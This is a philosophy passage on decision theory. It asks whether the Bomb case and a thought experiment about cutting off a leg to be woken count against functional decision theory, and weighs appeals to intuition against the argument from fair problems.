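Premise 1 of the argument from Bomb is Guaranteed Payoffs, which nobody who accepts FDT's advice in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem can accept. MacAskill also says that FDT does very poorly by the measure of utility achieved, whatever one means by that. Demski replies that what maximises utility is part of the dispute. A follower of FDT could say that CDT and EDT fail in Bomb, because they recommend the act with the lower expected utility before the prediction. Against that person, the argument from Bomb begs the question as much as the argument from fair problems does against a two-boxer. Schwarz admits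 that neither side can argue from neutral premises about the $1 blackmail payment, and the same is true of Bomb.

But the argument from Bomb doesn't have to begin with a principle. MacAskill can describe the case and ask people what they would do. Someone who has no view about Guaranteed Payoffs may find it obvious that the agent should take Right, and would then have a reason to doubt FDT that didn't come from CDT. One-boxers appeal to undecided people in the same way when they compare their winnings with those of two-boxers. Both arguments can persuade someone who hasn't taken a side, but many people are drawn to both.

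Yudkowsky and Soares allow intuitions a limited role. They expect people to find some of FDT's recommendations odd, and grant that enough oddness might be a sign that FDT will lose in some fair problem nobody has thought of yet. On this view, a reaction to Bomb matters only as a clue to where followers of FDT might earn less. A critic thinks the agent's death is already a failure, and doesn't need another problem in which FDT does worse on average to show it.

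The June 2026 post contains a case that illustrates this better than Bomb. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor with 99.9% accuracy simulates each person and wakes only those it predicts will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later, for no further benefit. Waking up is worth far more than a leg. About 999 of every 1,000 people who would cut off a leg wake up, compared with about one in 1,000 of those who wouldn't. FDT therefore recommends cutting off the leg when the time comes.

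The case passes the same-policy test, and FDT's followers do far better on average. In Bomb, a defender of FDT can reply that its followers will almost never be harmed by following it. She can't say that here, because nearly all of them wake up, live for thirty years and then cut off a leg, when keeping it could no longer put them back to sleep. Anyone who thinks they are right to do so will probably accept Left in Bomb too, but those who think they should keep the leg have to reject premise 1 of the argument from fair problems, however carefully its defenders define fairness.
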